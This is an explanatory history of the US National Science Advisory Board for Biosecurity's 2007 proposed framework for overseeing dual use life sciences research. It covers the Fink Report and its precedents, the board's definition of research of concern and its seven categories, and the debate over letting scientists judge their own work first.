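# The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's 2007 Proposed Framework for Overseeing Dual Use Research

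## 2001 to 2006: the anthrax letters, the Fink Report and a new advisory board

In June 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, proposed a way of overseeing biological research whose results other people could misuse. Its report, the *Proposed Framework for the Oversight of Dual Use Life Sciences Research*, had no legal force. It defined "dual use research of concern", listed seven kinds of result that deserve special care, and left the first judgement on any project to the scientist running it. Federal rules later grew out of the proposal, and a new policy replaced them only in July 2026. It was unclear before 2007, and still is, how far a government can rely on scientists to notice the dangers in their own work.

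In arms control, "dual use" describes civilian technology that also has military uses, but the term has a slightly different meaning in biology. Shea (2007), in *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, a briefing for the US Congress, quotes the board's charter, which defines it as research "with legitimate scientific purpose that may be misused" to threaten public health or national security. For example, a laboratory that studies how a bacterium survives an antibiotic, hoping to find a better drug, also learns something that might help a person who wants to cause harm.

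That danger is unlike the ones biologists were used to. Better containment and training help prevent accidental escapes, and locks, inventories and background checks help prevent theft, but these precautions do little about a published result, which anyone can read and nobody can take back. Obtaining materials is not an obstacle either. According to the National Research Council's *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (2007), nuclear weapons research needs rare and costly equipment that outsiders can watch for, while much of the equipment for making a dangerous biological agent is found in ordinary laboratories.

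US law at the start of the 2000s dealt with accidents and theft. Safety rules protected laboratory workers and their surroundings. Congress passed laws in 2001 and 2002 that required laboratories to register if they held certain dangerous pathogens, known as "select agents", and barred some people from handling them. Nobody was responsible for judging, before an experiment began, whether its results might be misused and do more harm than good. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) identified that gap and proposed a way to fill it. It is usually called the Fink Report, after the chairman of the committee that wrote it, Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

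### The letters and the papers

In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, letters containing anthrax spores went through the US mail, and bioterrorism became a concrete fear. The work that led to the Fink Report had begun before then. According to Harris (2019), the National Academy of Sciences decided in the summer of 2001, before the attacks, to explore setting up a committee on the oversight of dual use research, partly because of a disputed Australian paper on mousepox. The letters were also a poor example of the dual use research problem, because they carried a long-known bacterium and involved the misuse of a dangerous agent, whatever part published research may have played.

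The letters created urgency and then led to new funding. According to the National Research Council committee, the 2003 federal budget added between $6 billion and $10 billion for biodefence research. To defend against a pathogen, researchers have to find out what makes it dangerous, so the committee expected the new money to produce more of the work that worried people. The committee began meeting in April 2002 and published its report in October 2003.

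The committee discussed three recent papers at length. In the mousepox study, which the *Journal of Virology* published in February 2001, Australian researchers were trying to make wild mice infertile for pest control. They ended up with a virus that killed even mice vaccinated against mousepox. Mousepox poses no danger to people, but it is related to smallpox, and critics feared that someone could use the paper to make a smallpox virus that defeats the vaccine.

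The researchers had asked colleagues whether they should submit the paper. The journal's reviewers and editors raised no concern about misuse, and when complaints arrived after publication, the editor-in-chief reconsidered the decision to publish and stood by it. The National Research Council committee agreed with him, arguing that similar findings were already in print and that an open warning allowed other scientists to prepare a defence. This is a reasonable argument for publication, but the case is less reassuring about advance review. The most troubling result had surprised the researchers themselves, and anyone reviewing their plans would have seen a pest-control project.

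The second paper, from 2002, came from Eckard Wimmer's group, which had made infectious poliovirus from chemically synthesised material. News coverage suggested that terrorists could now build any virus from ingredients anyone could buy. Dave Weldon, a Republican congressman from Florida, introduced a resolution criticising the journal *Science* for publishing the work, but it did not pass. The committee did not share the alarm, arguing that virologists had known since 1981 that something like this was possible and that Wimmer's method was too laborious to offer a terrorist any advantage. The second point soon became outdated. The poliovirus project had taken three years, but in 2003, as the National Research Council later noted, another virus of about the same size took only two weeks to make.

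Rosengard and colleagues, also in 2002, compared a protein from the smallpox virus with its counterpart in vaccinia, the mild virus used as the smallpox vaccine. The smallpox version was nearly a hundred times more active against one part of the human immune system. The worry was that the comparison might hint at how to make a harmless, easily obtained virus harmful. According to a commentary in the same journal, such a virus was very unlikely to come close to smallpox, and the committee added that the finding could point towards new treatments.

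The National Research Council committee therefore would not have suppressed any of the three papers, though it conceded that the mousepox and smallpox papers carried more risk than the poliovirus one. It concluded that weighing such papers takes scientific training, sometimes in more than one field, and that the answer depends on the details of each case. The committee gave this as a main reason for preferring self-governance to regulations that would define in advance which research is acceptable.

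### The recombinant DNA precedent

The committee borrowed heavily from biologists' earlier experience of governing themselves. In the early 1970s, when researchers learned to combine DNA from different species, some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous organism. They met in 1975 at Asilomar, California, to discuss the risks, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research.

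Under these guidelines, researchers are responsible for working safely. Before starting, they submit the experimental design to an Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) at their university or company. Shea says the members are typically laboratory staff and people who know recombinant DNA technology, biological safety and the institution's policies. A national body above the local committees, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, advised NIH.

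Despite their name, the Guidelines are compulsory for many institutions. Any institution that receives NIH support for recombinant DNA research must have an IBC, and several other federal agencies have made compliance a condition of their own support. About 400 IBCs had registered with NIH by the time of the Fink Report, most of them at universities. Companies that receive no such support need not comply, although some do to show that they meet a high standard. Penalties for noncompliance have been rare.

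This model was appealing because it had worked well over time. NIH revised the guidelines several times as evidence came in, dropping the early prohibitions and exempting nearly all experiments except those involving human pathogens and restricted animal and plant pathogens. A statute would have been much harder to loosen or tighten. The National Research Council committee knew of no reported case of disease caused by a recombinant organism.

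The committee had other reasons to avoid regulation. It thought that vague official categories of "sensitive" research would scare scientists away from biodefence, and that this would harm the country more than the occasional unwise publication. It also doubted that strict rules in one country could achieve much when the same knowledge and skills were available everywhere. Some members told Miller, in *Scientists Brave New Bioterrorism World*, that they had also acted to keep the federal government from imposing something stricter.

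The committee acknowledged a weakness in the precedent in an endnote: the scientists at Asilomar had considered accidents, but not the possibility that someone might make a dangerous organism on purpose. A safety committee judges whether an organism could get out of the laboratory and hurt someone, and it can draw on decades of experience with containment. To judge misuse, its members have to imagine what a hostile stranger might do with a finding, and a long record of preventing accidents is not much evidence that they can. Elisa Harris, who had worked on an alternative system of oversight, told a National Research Council committee in June 2006 that neither self-governance nor regulation would be enough alone and that the country needed both.

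### What the Fink committee proposed

The plan would first change the form on which researchers already described their experiments to an IBC. Researchers would also state whether they judged a project to fall into one of seven classes of "experiments of concern", such as work showing how to make a vaccine ineffective. The IBC would then weigh the likely benefits against the danger of misuse. The National Research Council committee expected most projects either to go ahead after this review or to move up for further consideration.

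Projects referred for higher review would have gone to an enlarged Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, and possibly to the director of NIH, for approval or denial. Although the plan relied heavily on self-governance, national reviewers could have recommended changes to a study or advised against doing it at all. The National Research Council committee wanted the process to cover every public and private institution, regardless of who funded the work. It recognised that IBCs would need new expertise, more training and more money, but did not estimate the cost.

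The committee wanted journals, rather than the government, to review manuscripts, building on a joint statement on security that a group of journal editors had issued in February 2003. If the government needed to keep a basic research result secret, it should formally classify it, as a 1985 presidential directive already provided. But by the time a manuscript reaches a journal, the researchers have often presented the work at meetings and discussed it with colleagues. The committee therefore emphasized the earliest stage, and the need for researchers who know enough about misuse to tell their IBC when something looks wrong.

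A new national board would advise on all of this, bring scientists and security experts together, keep the list of experiments up to date, and help journal editors who wanted a second opinion on a manuscript. The committee considered making the board independent of government, which might have won more trust from scientists, but decided that placing it in the Department of Health and Human Services would give it better access to decision-makers.

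### The board gets to work

The government took up this last idea first. The NSABB's *Charter* is dated 4 March 2004, the same day Tommy Thompson, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, announced the board. The Fink committee had suggested calling it the "National Science Advisory Board for Biodefense", but the department changed the last word to "Biosecurity". Miller reported in *New US board for biosecurity* that the programme would work through voluntary guidelines, without laws or penalties.

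The charter gave the board twelve tasks. The board was to develop criteria for identifying dual use research, guidelines for overseeing it, and recommendations for a code of conduct and for mandatory training at federally funded institutions. It would also advise on national policy for publishing sensitive results, on how IBCs should review projects, and on when they should refer a project for higher-level review. An institution whose IBC had rejected a proposal could ask the board for advice. The remaining tasks included international coordination and anything else the Secretary might assign.

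These tasks were all advisory. The board could not approve or stop an experiment, or order a journal to do anything. Its remit was also narrower than the Fink committee's plan, because it covered oversight only of research that the federal government conducts or supports. Privately funded laboratories might follow the board's advice, but the board was not asked to design rules for them.

The Secretary could appoint up to 25 voting members, none of them federal employees, from fields that included microbiology, public health, plant health, law enforcement and scientific publishing. Federal agencies had non-voting seats. The board's first web page listed 15 agencies and departments (NSABB, 2004), and by the following year there were 18 ex officio members, including some from the Department of Agriculture and the intelligence agencies. An NIH office managed the board, at an estimated cost of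 about $976,000 a year, according to CIDRAP's *HHS sets up board to combat misuse of biotech research*.

Appointments took more than a year, and the board first met on 30 June 2005. The transcript of the NSABB's *Inaugural Meeting* (2005) is a good guide to what the board's sponsors hoped for. Elias Zerhouni, the director of NIH, said that existing laws on dangerous pathogens were not enough and called for a "culture of responsibility". He thought this goal would be reached when scientists asked of their own work, "could this be misused?" Paul Keim, a board member, was more worried about careless restrictions. He described a race against bioterrorists and warned that such restrictions could deprive the country of "the greatest scientific engine the world has ever seen".

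Within months, the Secretary asked the board for its opinion on a real case. Researchers had reconstructed the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and *Science* was to publish the work in October 2005. Shea reports that the members agreed unanimously that the scientific benefit outweighed the risk of misuse, and suggested that an editorial on the security questions accompany the article. *Science* ran one in the same issue. The episode showed that the board could quickly assess a finished manuscript, but by then the virus already existed.

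The board's main work was on general guidance. On 13 July 2006, according to its minutes (NSABB 2006), the members voted unanimously for draft criteria for identifying research of concern. Most comments on an earlier version had asked for clearer wording or a change of emphasis, and a recurring request was for the criteria to state how immediate and how wide a threat had to be. The working group had therefore reworded them to stress that research is of concern only if someone could misapply its results directly and with broad consequences. Dennis Kasper, the chairman, said that people skilled in biological research, such as the scientists leading the projects, should make the assessment.

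The board also approved a set of tools for deciding how to communicate sensitive findings. Users first weigh the risks and benefits of releasing the information, then consider options ranging from immediate publication to delay, changes in content or, in rare cases, no publication. An earlier draft was a questionnaire, which the working group turned into a list of "points to consider" after complaints that it would become a regulatory burden.

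A third draft gave advice on writing codes of conduct. Under it, scientists would assess their own research for possible misuse, report concerns and train others to recognise them. Mark Nance, who presented the draft, said a code can make good people better but has a negligible effect on those who intend harm.

None of the three drafts specified who would have to use them, or at what point in a project. The board's working groups had found that people could not comment usefully on a set of criteria without knowing this. So when the NSABB (2006) sent the drafts to the government, it recommended delaying broad public comment until the drafts were part of a single oversight framework, which a new working group had begun to write.

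## June 2007: the definition of research of concern and its seven categories

On 19 April 2007, the full board considered the working group's draft, NSABB's *Proposed Strategies for Minimizing the Potential Misuse of Life Sciences Research* (2007). According to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2007), members wanted the title to make clear that they were offering a first step and not detailed guidance, so they called the version issued in June a "proposed framework".

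The term "dual use" was too broad to help the working group decide which research to watch. In March 2006, Kasper had conceded in *Draft Criteria for Identifying Dual Use Research* that most if not all life sciences research could count as dual use. The board therefore reserved the name "dual use research of concern" (DURC) for the small part of dual use research with the highest potential for misuse, and wrote a one-sentence criterion to identify it.

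### The criterion, phrase by phrase

A project meets the criterion if, "based on current understanding", scientists can expect it to yield knowledge, products or technologies with a dangerous use. The danger must be "reasonably anticipated", and the results must be open to being "directly misapplied by others" in a way that threatens people's health and safety, crops and other plants, animals, the environment, or "materiel". The board uses "materiel" to mean non-biological resources. Apart from small changes to the list of threats, the wording is the same as the board approved in July 2006.

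The phrase "based on current understanding" means that assessors use what scientists know at the time, without hindsight or guesses about what future techniques might make possible. A sound assessment can therefore go out of date. The Fink committee, for example, judged that synthesising poliovirus was too laborious to help a terrorist, and that view was soon outdated. The board wanted scientists to reassess their projects periodically, and it expected to revise the criterion too.

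"Reasonably anticipated" excludes misuse that is merely conceivable. At the proposal stage, it also excludes results nobody could have foreseen. The mousepox study would probably not have met this criterion as a proposal, but arguably did once the results were in. The working group acknowledged that research can produce surprises and gave this as a reason for repeated assessment. Jo Husbands of the National Academies still thought the draft's treatment of the issue was inadequate. She told the board in April 2007 that the draft, unlike the Fink Report, had not discussed unanticipated results, and that a local system would give researchers somewhere to report them.

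The board used "directly misapplied" to express what NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2006) calls "immediacy". The phrase excludes findings that a hostile person could use only after making further discoveries. Without "directly", the criterion would cover much basic biology, because almost any weapon would depend in part on knowledge of how cells and microbes work.

The words "by others" mean that the danger lies in what other people might do with the results. According to the slides for the July 2006 meeting (NSABB (2006)), dual use concerns are about the misapplication of what research produces, "not the conduct of the research itself". An accidental infection in the laboratory therefore falls under the safety rules. The criterion applies to legitimate research, so it is not meant to catch a scientist with bad intentions.

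The list of threatened things is very broad. The working group's explanation extended it to livestock, fish farming, wildlife, pets, wild trees and whole ecosystems. The board's charter used the term "national security", but members found that people understood it in different ways. In July 2006 Stanley Lemon, a board member, suggested referring to the security of society in general, which scientists abroad might accept more readily. Others worried that the word "global" would imply that the board expected other countries to adopt its text. Members decided to use "national security" less often, and the criterion lists the things at risk instead.

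The definition of a "biological agent" is just as wide. The NSABB took it from a federal criminal statute, and it covers any microorganism or infectious substance that can cause disease, damage the environment, or degrade food, water, equipment or supplies. The inclusion of equipment and supplies helps explain why materiel is on the list. Unlike the select agent rules, which apply to named pathogens, the criterion could apply to work on any organism.

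The board was concerned with threats to populations, so a finding that could help someone harm only a single person would not qualify. Its members also insisted that, although research of concern might need special care from the start, the label did not mean that anyone should stop the work or withhold the results. The board had already acted on this view when it supported publication of the work on the 1918 influenza virus, even though it later listed reviving a vanished virus among the things scientists should watch for.

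### From experiments to results

The working group acknowledged that its list of seven categories started from the seven "experiments of concern" in the Fink Report. In early slides, the board's Criteria for Identifying Dual Use Research and Results Working Group included the Fink experiments among the categories for discussion and asked members whether any needed changing, and most had changed by 2007.

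| Experiments of concern (Fink Report) | Categories of results (NSABB, 2007) | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Making a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent | Greater harmful consequences from an agent or toxin | Toxins added |
| Showing how to defeat a vaccine | Disrupted immunity or weaker immunisation, without a clinical or agricultural justification | Wider, because it covers immunity of every kind, but with an exemption |
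| Making an agent resist useful antibiotics or antivirals; helping it escape diagnosis or detection | Resistance to useful prevention or treatment, or an ability to evade detection | Two classes merged |
| Making a pathogen more transmissible; turning an agent or toxin into a weapon | Greater stability, transmissibility or ease of dissemination | Two classes merged, and "weaponization" dropped |
| Altering a pathogen's host range | Altered host range, or altered tropism (the tissues an agent attacks) | Tropism named in the category itself |
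| No equivalent | A host population more susceptible to harm | New |
| No separate class, though synthesis of smallpox virus was an example of weaponization | A novel agent or toxin, or a revived eradicated or extinct agent | New as a category |

The working group dropped "weaponization" because life scientists did not all understand the word the same way. It chose "dissemination" instead, as a key part of the word's meaning. The Fink class had also included making pathogens hardier in the environment, which the board covered by referring to stability.

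The category of revived agents was not entirely new in 2007, since the National Research Council committee had already mentioned making smallpox virus from scratch. But the committee treated this as a step towards a weapon, while the board considered the return of a vanished disease a concern in itself, whatever the purpose of the work. The category of host susceptibility is more clearly new, because it covers changes in the potential victims, whereas the Fink list covered changes in the microbe or in the defences against it.

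The exact number of categories matters little. The board's July 2006 document contains a second version of the list with only six, in which drug resistance and evasion of detection are separate entries and changes to immunity are combined with changes to host range. The board did not need to draw exact boundaries between categories because its list served a different purpose from the Fink committee's.

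The Fink committee wanted informed scientists and doctors to review and discuss any experiment in its classes before anyone did it or, if someone had already done it, before publication in full detail. The board's categories describe kinds of results that are especially likely to meet the criterion. If a project might produce one of them, the assessor should think harder about whether the criterion applies, and may well decide that it does not. A project outside all seven categories is still DURC if it meets the criterion.

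Because the definition rests on a general criterion, it can cover dangers that nobody has listed, without waiting for a revision. The Fink committee had limited its own list to microbes and predicted that a wider one would be needed over time. The drawback of a general criterion is that scientists cannot rule a project in or out just by checking it against the seven categories, and must still use their judgement.

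### Likely and unlikely cases

To help with that judgement, the working group gave reasons for its categories and, in most cases, contrasted research that might be of concern with research that probably would not be.

Disrupting immunity could expose people, animals and plants to diseases they would otherwise resist. The working group's example of research that might be of concern was altering a virus to weaken the immune response to it, which is close to what happened with mousepox. Research on how drugs for cancer or autoimmune disease suppress the immune system also fits the category, but the working group thought it unlikely to be of concern. The exemption for work with a "clinical and/or agricultural justification" seems meant for cases like this. It is awkwardly worded, though, because the mousepox researchers were trying to control a pest and could have claimed an agricultural justification.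 Even if exempt, their work could still have been judged of concern, because research outside the categories can meet the criterion.

The category on resistance and detection exists because health and the economy could suffer greatly if doctors or farmers could no longer detect, prevent or treat a disease. Making a dangerous bacterium resistant to a useful drug might therefore be of concern, and the working group included bacteria that attack crops. Biologists also routinely make harmless laboratory microbes resistant to antibiotics so that they can select the ones they want to keep, but the working group did not expect this to qualify.

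A population with weakened defences is easier to harm, even with an ordinary pathogen. For the host susceptibility category, the working group's example of possible concern was a microbe altered to block part of its host's normal defences. It contrasted this with developing drugs that prevent the rejection of transplanted organs, and with experiments that make a laboratory mouse unusually sensitive to infection or radiation. The board used "host population" to mean that misuse could affect a group broadly, and a treatment given to one patient or one mouse does not obviously offer a way to do that.

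An agent that spreads more easily can escape attempts to contain it and make more people sick than hospitals can treat. Genetic changes that increase transmission might therefore be of concern, as might changes to the route of transmission. The working group acknowledged that dissemination was difficult to judge and gave hard cases as examples. Researchers in gene therapy try to improve the carriers that deliver genes into a patient's cells, and agricultural researchers try to improve the spraying of microbes that control pests. Both have good reasons to want efficient delivery, but an attacker would want it too. The working group attributed part of the difficulty to questions of scale and intent.

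Changes in host range are worrying because the new hosts may have no protection or treatment. The working group mentioned animal diseases altered to infect people and plant diseases altered to attack more varieties of the same crop. However, vaccine developers sometimes change a virus's host range while weakening it, and other researchers do so to study a human disease in animals. The working group considered both kinds of work unlikely to be DURC.

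Novel and revived agents raise a similar worry, since a population may have no immunity to them and doctors may have no test or treatment. A footnote limits the concern to agents for which at least one of these protections is missing, so a new strain would not qualify if people are already immune to it, standard tests can detect it and familiar drugs can control it.

### Two kinds of influenza research

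For the remaining category, harmful consequences, the working group thought that information on how to make seasonal influenza as deadly as the 1918 pandemic strain would likely be of concern. It thought that routine studies of virulence, such as searching a microbe's genes for those that contribute to disease, likely would not be.

Suppose that a laboratory proposes to make the deadlier seasonal strain. Scientists already know how lethal the 1918 virus was and how easily seasonal influenza spreads between people, so current understanding is enough to recognise the danger. The dangerous result is easy to anticipate because it is the project's aim. Other people could misapply it directly, since they would need the skill to repeat the work but would not have to discover anything new. The threat would be to whole populations. The proposal therefore meets every part of the criterion, but the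 laboratory might still have a good reason for the work, and the label alone would not forbid it.

Suppose that another laboratory wants to know which of the virus's genes contribute to illness. The Fink committee had observed that the great majority of experiments on harmful bacteria and viruses try to establish exactly what makes them harmful, so if fitting the category were enough, most research on infectious disease would be of concern. The study will foreseeably produce knowledge about virulence, and someone might conceivably misuse it one day. But a hostile reader who learned that a gene contributes to a disease still wouldn't know how to make the disease worse. Finding out would take a good deal more research, which might fail, so the misuse would not be direct and the study does not meet the criterion.

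Harder cases lie between these two. A laboratory might compare a mild strain with a deadly one to learn what accounts for the difference, as Rosengard and colleagues did with smallpox and vaccinia. People may disagree, as they did then, about how far the comparison would help an attacker. To apply the criterion, both sides have to judge how much work, and how difficult, can lie between a finding and its misuse before the misuse is no longer "direct", and the criterion does not specify a limit.

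### Where assessors disagree

The working group called applying the criterion "a subjective and sometimes challenging task" and expected the answer to vary with the assessor's knowledge, experience and judgement. The board found that its own members disagreed about whether research met the criterion, even though they had written the definition and had been discussing it for well over a year. When they put the framework forward, they asked the public whether the criterion was too broad or too narrow.

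Whether a study counts as research of concern depends mainly on the words "directly" and "reasonably anticipated", and most of the disagreement is about them. Applying either one requires a prediction. The other phrases leave less to argue about, because almost any serious harm would affect something on the list of threatened things, and a published result is available to "others".

Whether research can be directly misused depends partly on who would misuse it. The criterion does not specify how skilled the "others" are, and a well-equipped government laboratory could use findings that would be worthless to an amateur. Two assessors who agree on the science in a paper may therefore reach different conclusions because one is thinking of a state weapons programme and the other of a lone attacker.

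"Reasonably anticipated" is ambiguous in a different way. In its July 2006 draft, the board said that assessors would need to judge the "probability or foreseeability" of misuse, but these are different tests. A house fire in any given year is foreseeable but improbable. In April 2007, the members described DURC as an issue of low probability and high consequences. On that view, assessors will flag almost nothing if they require misuse to be probable, but may flag a great deal if they require only that it be foreseeable.

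Alan Pearson of the Center for Arms Control and Nonproliferation argued at the April meeting that the board had taken a step back from the Fink Report. He accepted that assessing a project's risk would always be subjective, but said that deciding which projects need such an assessment "should be neither subjective nor difficult" and that the Fink committee had provided objective criteria for it. He warned that researchers and institutions would apply the board's wording inconsistently, and that nobody could set standards of compliance for a test that depends on each person's knowledge and experience. He suggested that institutions give researchers a questionnaire and use the answers to decide which projects need a closer look.

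Pearson was right that these are separate steps, and the board could have used its seven categories for the screening he wanted. But he made the Fink list sound more mechanical than it was. A biologist can usually tell from a plan whether an experiment is supposed to make a microbe resist a drug, but must still judge whether the drug is "therapeutically useful" or whether a small change in virulence counts. A screen based on types of experiment would also send a lot of harmless work to committees. The board was anxious not to slow research down, and avoiding this left it with a definition that different people could apply differently in good faith.

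The board did not know how much research its definition would cover. Tentative analyses suggested a very small proportion, and members asked for changes to a diagram in the report to show this. Stuart Levy, a member, wanted to include an estimate of the number of projects, but the board said it could not quantify the amount. At a later consultation, the NSABB asked panellists what share of the research at their own institution or company the criterion would capture. Their answers would depend on how they read the word "directly" in the criterion. Very few projects would qualify if it means "without any more research", but many more would if it means "without another breakthrough".

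## 2007 to 2010: scientists judge first, institutions review, critics respond

Under the board's plan, the principal investigator (PI), the scientist who leads a project and is responsible for it, would interpret the criterion first. A local committee would then review the projects that PIs had flagged. The working group had studied how American institutions already oversaw research on recombinant DNA, human subjects and animals, and it took the idea of a local committee from those systems.

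### From training to publication

NSABB's proposed procedure began with mandatory, continuing education for PIs and their staff, because a PI who had never heard of DURC would not look for it. The PI would then compare each project with the criterion and could ask colleagues for a second opinion. NSABB said institutions could rely on the PI's judgement in most cases and might provide an expert to help with difficult ones.

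If the PI found nothing of concern, the work would go ahead without committee review. The PI would still have to reassess it periodically, especially before presenting or publishing results. Kasper's slides for the April 2007 meeting, NSABB's *Proposed Strategies for Minimizing the Potential Misuse of Information from Dual Use* (2007), add an annual assurance, in which researchers would formally attest that they had been assessing their work. This would confirm that they had made the assessments, but not that the assessments were correct.

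The working group also suggested a check box on applications for new grants and competitive renewals. The PI would use it to confirm that someone had evaluated the project's dual use potential and to indicate whether there was any.

A flagged project would go to what the board called an institutional review entity. The obvious candidate was the institution's existing IBC, which would review many of the worrying experiments anyway because they involve recombinant DNA. It could also add temporary members who understood how research could be misused. Alternatively, an institution could set up a separate committee, share one with its neighbours or hire a commercial one.

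The committee would decide whether the project really was DURC and, if so, how to manage the risk. Appendix 4 of the June report gave members questions about what the research might produce, how someone could misuse it, how likely that was and how much damage it could do. They would also consider the benefits of the work and ways to make misuse less likely. The PI would then carry out the project under the measures the committee set, and could appeal against its decision. The institution could refer a hard case to the federal government.

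Risk management was the least developed part of the plan. Gerald Epstein of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the board in April that researchers needed practical help making projects less worrying, for example by changing an experiment to yield the same scientific value at lower risk. Pearson complained that the draft did not say who would choose among the options or whether oversight would continue afterwards. The board agreed that the section needed work and asked scientists and the public for ideas.

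When the results were ready, the PI would use the communication tools that the board had approved in 2006, which set out choices about a paper's content, timing and distribution. Kasper said that the board did not expect scientists to use the tools for every paper.

### How much was voluntary

The June report was only advice to the government, so it did not require PIs to assess anything. But the system it described would have been mandatory for most academic scientists if the government had adopted it in full.

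The board proposed that federal agencies issue guidelines instead of regulations. Guidelines can still be compulsory for anyone who wants federal money, as the NIH rules on recombinant DNA are. The board also proposed mandatory education and penalties for noncompliance, and it raised the possibility of making compliance a condition of funding. Kasper had presented that condition as a recommendation in April. The board relied on voluntary compliance only for institutions not covered by federal policy, such as companies that pay for their own research, and it postponed evaluating how well that worked.

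Agencies could also set binding rules for their own scientists without waiting for a national policy. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did so in March 2007, three months before the board's report, with its internal policy *Oversight and Clearance of Dual-Use Research of Concern* (2007).

Pearson thought voluntary guidelines were too weak. He told the April meeting that compliance with them was "less than universal" and asked for mandatory federal regulations that would also cover privately funded laboratories. He said regulations need not be onerous and local institutions could still do most of the oversight. Kasper answered that the framework would undoubtedly need changes, so releasing it as a proposed regulation was inappropriate. He had put off detailed recommendations on compliance because the subject was so complex. The board then added a passage to its introduction citing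 the flexibility of the recombinant DNA guidelines.

The board and its critics disagreed less about federally funded work than it seemed, since a funding condition with penalties is hard to ignore. They differed mainly over private laboratories. The board said its principles applied to those laboratories too, but it proposed no way to make them comply.

### Why the scientist would judge first

The board's main argument for self-identification was that PIs know their own work best, so they can best anticipate what a project will produce and how soon someone could misuse it. They are also present when an experiment goes in an unexpected direction, unlike a committee that read the proposal a year earlier. The board also had practical reasons. It expected few projects to qualify, so a PI's first assessment would usually be quick, and committees would not have to read thousands of harmless proposals.

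But PIs also have reasons not to examine their own work closely for dual use potential. Flagging a project brings paperwork and perhaps delay. Murray Cohen, a board member, worried that grant reviewers would see the proposed check box as a "don't fund" box. He also pointed out that the need for oversight will often arise in the middle of a grant, when there is no application to fill in.

John Steinbruner's group at the University of Maryland proposed compulsory peer review by independent reviewers with scientific and security expertise. Rappert (2014) explains in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* that the group saw a conflict of interest in letting researchers judge their own work and doubted that most of them knew enough about misuse. Harris also argued for a more effective approach than the existing American one and suggested small steps towards it.

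The board answered this objection only in part. It acknowledged that an independent evaluation might be more objective and might help PIs notice misuses they had overlooked, but it left that evaluation optional. Researchers also report their own use of animals or recombinant DNA, and few people object, but a colleague or an inspector can check those reports. It is much harder to show that a PI was wrong, let alone dishonest, in deciding that nobody could "directly" misuse a result.

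A hypothetical example shows what the arrangement could miss. Suppose an institution runs 1,000 projects, of which 5 are DURC. Its PIs flag 3 of the 5, along with 10 projects that turn out to be harmless. The committee reviews all 13, clears the 10 and puts safeguards on the 3. Its records look excellent, but the other 2 DURC projects are among the 987 it never sees, so it could not have caught them however carefully it reviewed the rest.

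If the institution checked a random quarter of the 987 projects, about 247, it would find half a missed case on average, and more often than not it would find none. The committee would have to read 19 times as many projects as the PIs had sent it. The board's worry about burdening research was therefore reasonable, at least as an argument against random checks.

Speakers at the April meeting suggested better ways to search. Pearson's questionnaire would let an institution look first at the unflagged projects whose answers stood out. Husbands proposed that institutions review all their research once, at the start, and expected the workload to fall quickly afterwards. The main purpose was to educate scientists, who after one full review would have some practice at recognising research of concern and might flag it themselves the next time. In the example, the full review would mean reading 987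 extra projects to find 2 cases, which would be inefficient if finding them were the only purpose.

### Did scientists know what to look for?

At a roundtable on the draft on 4 April 2007, research administrators, scientists and members of institutional biosafety committees warned that many principal investigators were ill equipped to identify research of concern. The board agreed, and its answer was education. In February 2008 it invited scientific and professional organisations to describe how much their members already knew. Their reports are in NSABB's *Minutes of Meeting* (2008).

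The Association of American Medical Colleges surveyed about 100 research deans, and 14 replied. All of them rated awareness of dual use research as low, except in fields such as virology and at institutions with high-containment laboratories. The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB), which represented about 80,000 researchers, surveyed the leaders of its 21 member societies. Only the immunologists had a committee on the subject or a journal that screened papers for it, and the others gave it low priority. These were small, informal surveys of leaders' impressions, but board members reported similar experiences. Michael Imperiale spoke to graduate students at the University of Michigan three years in a row and found no increase in the number who had heard of dual use research.

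Education did not guarantee agreement either. A federally funded biodefence centre in the south-eastern United States had offered an online course on dual use research since 2005, and more than 650 people had used it. When the centre surveyed its members in 2007, it found that two scientists leading the same project had "diametrically opposite" views on whether their work was of concern. The board's own members had also disagreed about cases, but these two scientists were judging their own research. Under the proposed procedure, whether their project reached the committee could have depended on which of them assessed it.

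This finding weakens the argument that the PI knows best. A PI knows what the experiment is likely to show, but assessing misuse also requires some idea of who might want the result and what they could do with it. PIs don't learn that by running a laboratory. Training can help, and some scientists welcomed it. The Federation of American Scientists reported that 92 percent of respondents to a survey about its online case studies wanted mandatory dual use education, although people who choose to take such a course are probably more interested than most. By 2009, NIH was using dual use cases adapted from the south-eastern centre's course in annual ethics training for its own researchers.

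### Why reviews found so little

If many scientists miss research of concern, reviewers who look for it independently might be expected to find more. Rappert, a sociologist at the University of Exeter who had commented on the draft at the April 2007 meeting, gathered the scattered figures on what journals and funders had found.

| Who was looking | What they looked at | What they found |
|---|---|---|
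| Journals of the American Society for Microbiology, after 2003 | A sample of 16,000 manuscripts | 3 sent for extra security review |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005 to 2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 with dual use potential, none rejected for it |
| Wellcome Trust, to the end of 2006 | Grant applications | 3 given extra scrutiny, none judged of concern on balance |
| Wellcome Trust, 2009 to early 2014 | Grant applications | 2 flagged, both turned down on scientific merit |

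The microbiology journals sent about one manuscript in 5,300 for extra review, and the Nature group identified about one in 2,600. When the board predicted that principal investigators would flag few projects, it relied on experience of this kind up to 2007. The low numbers surprised Rappert, because much of the new biodefence money had gone to the sort of work that should raise concern.

The figures from journals and funders give the board some support. These bodies do not depend entirely on researchers to report themselves, and they also found very few cases. But the figures do not show that few cases existed, since editors and grant reviewers may be no better than PIs at recognising them.

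Rappert's explanation begins with the practice of judging one paper or proposal at a time. Science is cumulative, so a defender of almost any finding can argue that earlier work had already pointed to it. The reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, for example, followed a long series of funded and published studies. By the time the last papers reached a journal, it was too late for reviewers to consider whether that line of research should have been funded.

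Weighing risks against benefits also favours approval. Reviewers have to estimate what unknown people might do with a finding at some unknown time, with hardly any past attacks to learn from. Most assume that research will bring benefits, while anyone who sees a danger has to demonstrate it. The board's framework told institutions how to organise a review but, as Rappert points out, gave them no method for comparing risks with benefits. Because nobody systematically collected the results of reviews, institutions could not learn from each other's decisions.

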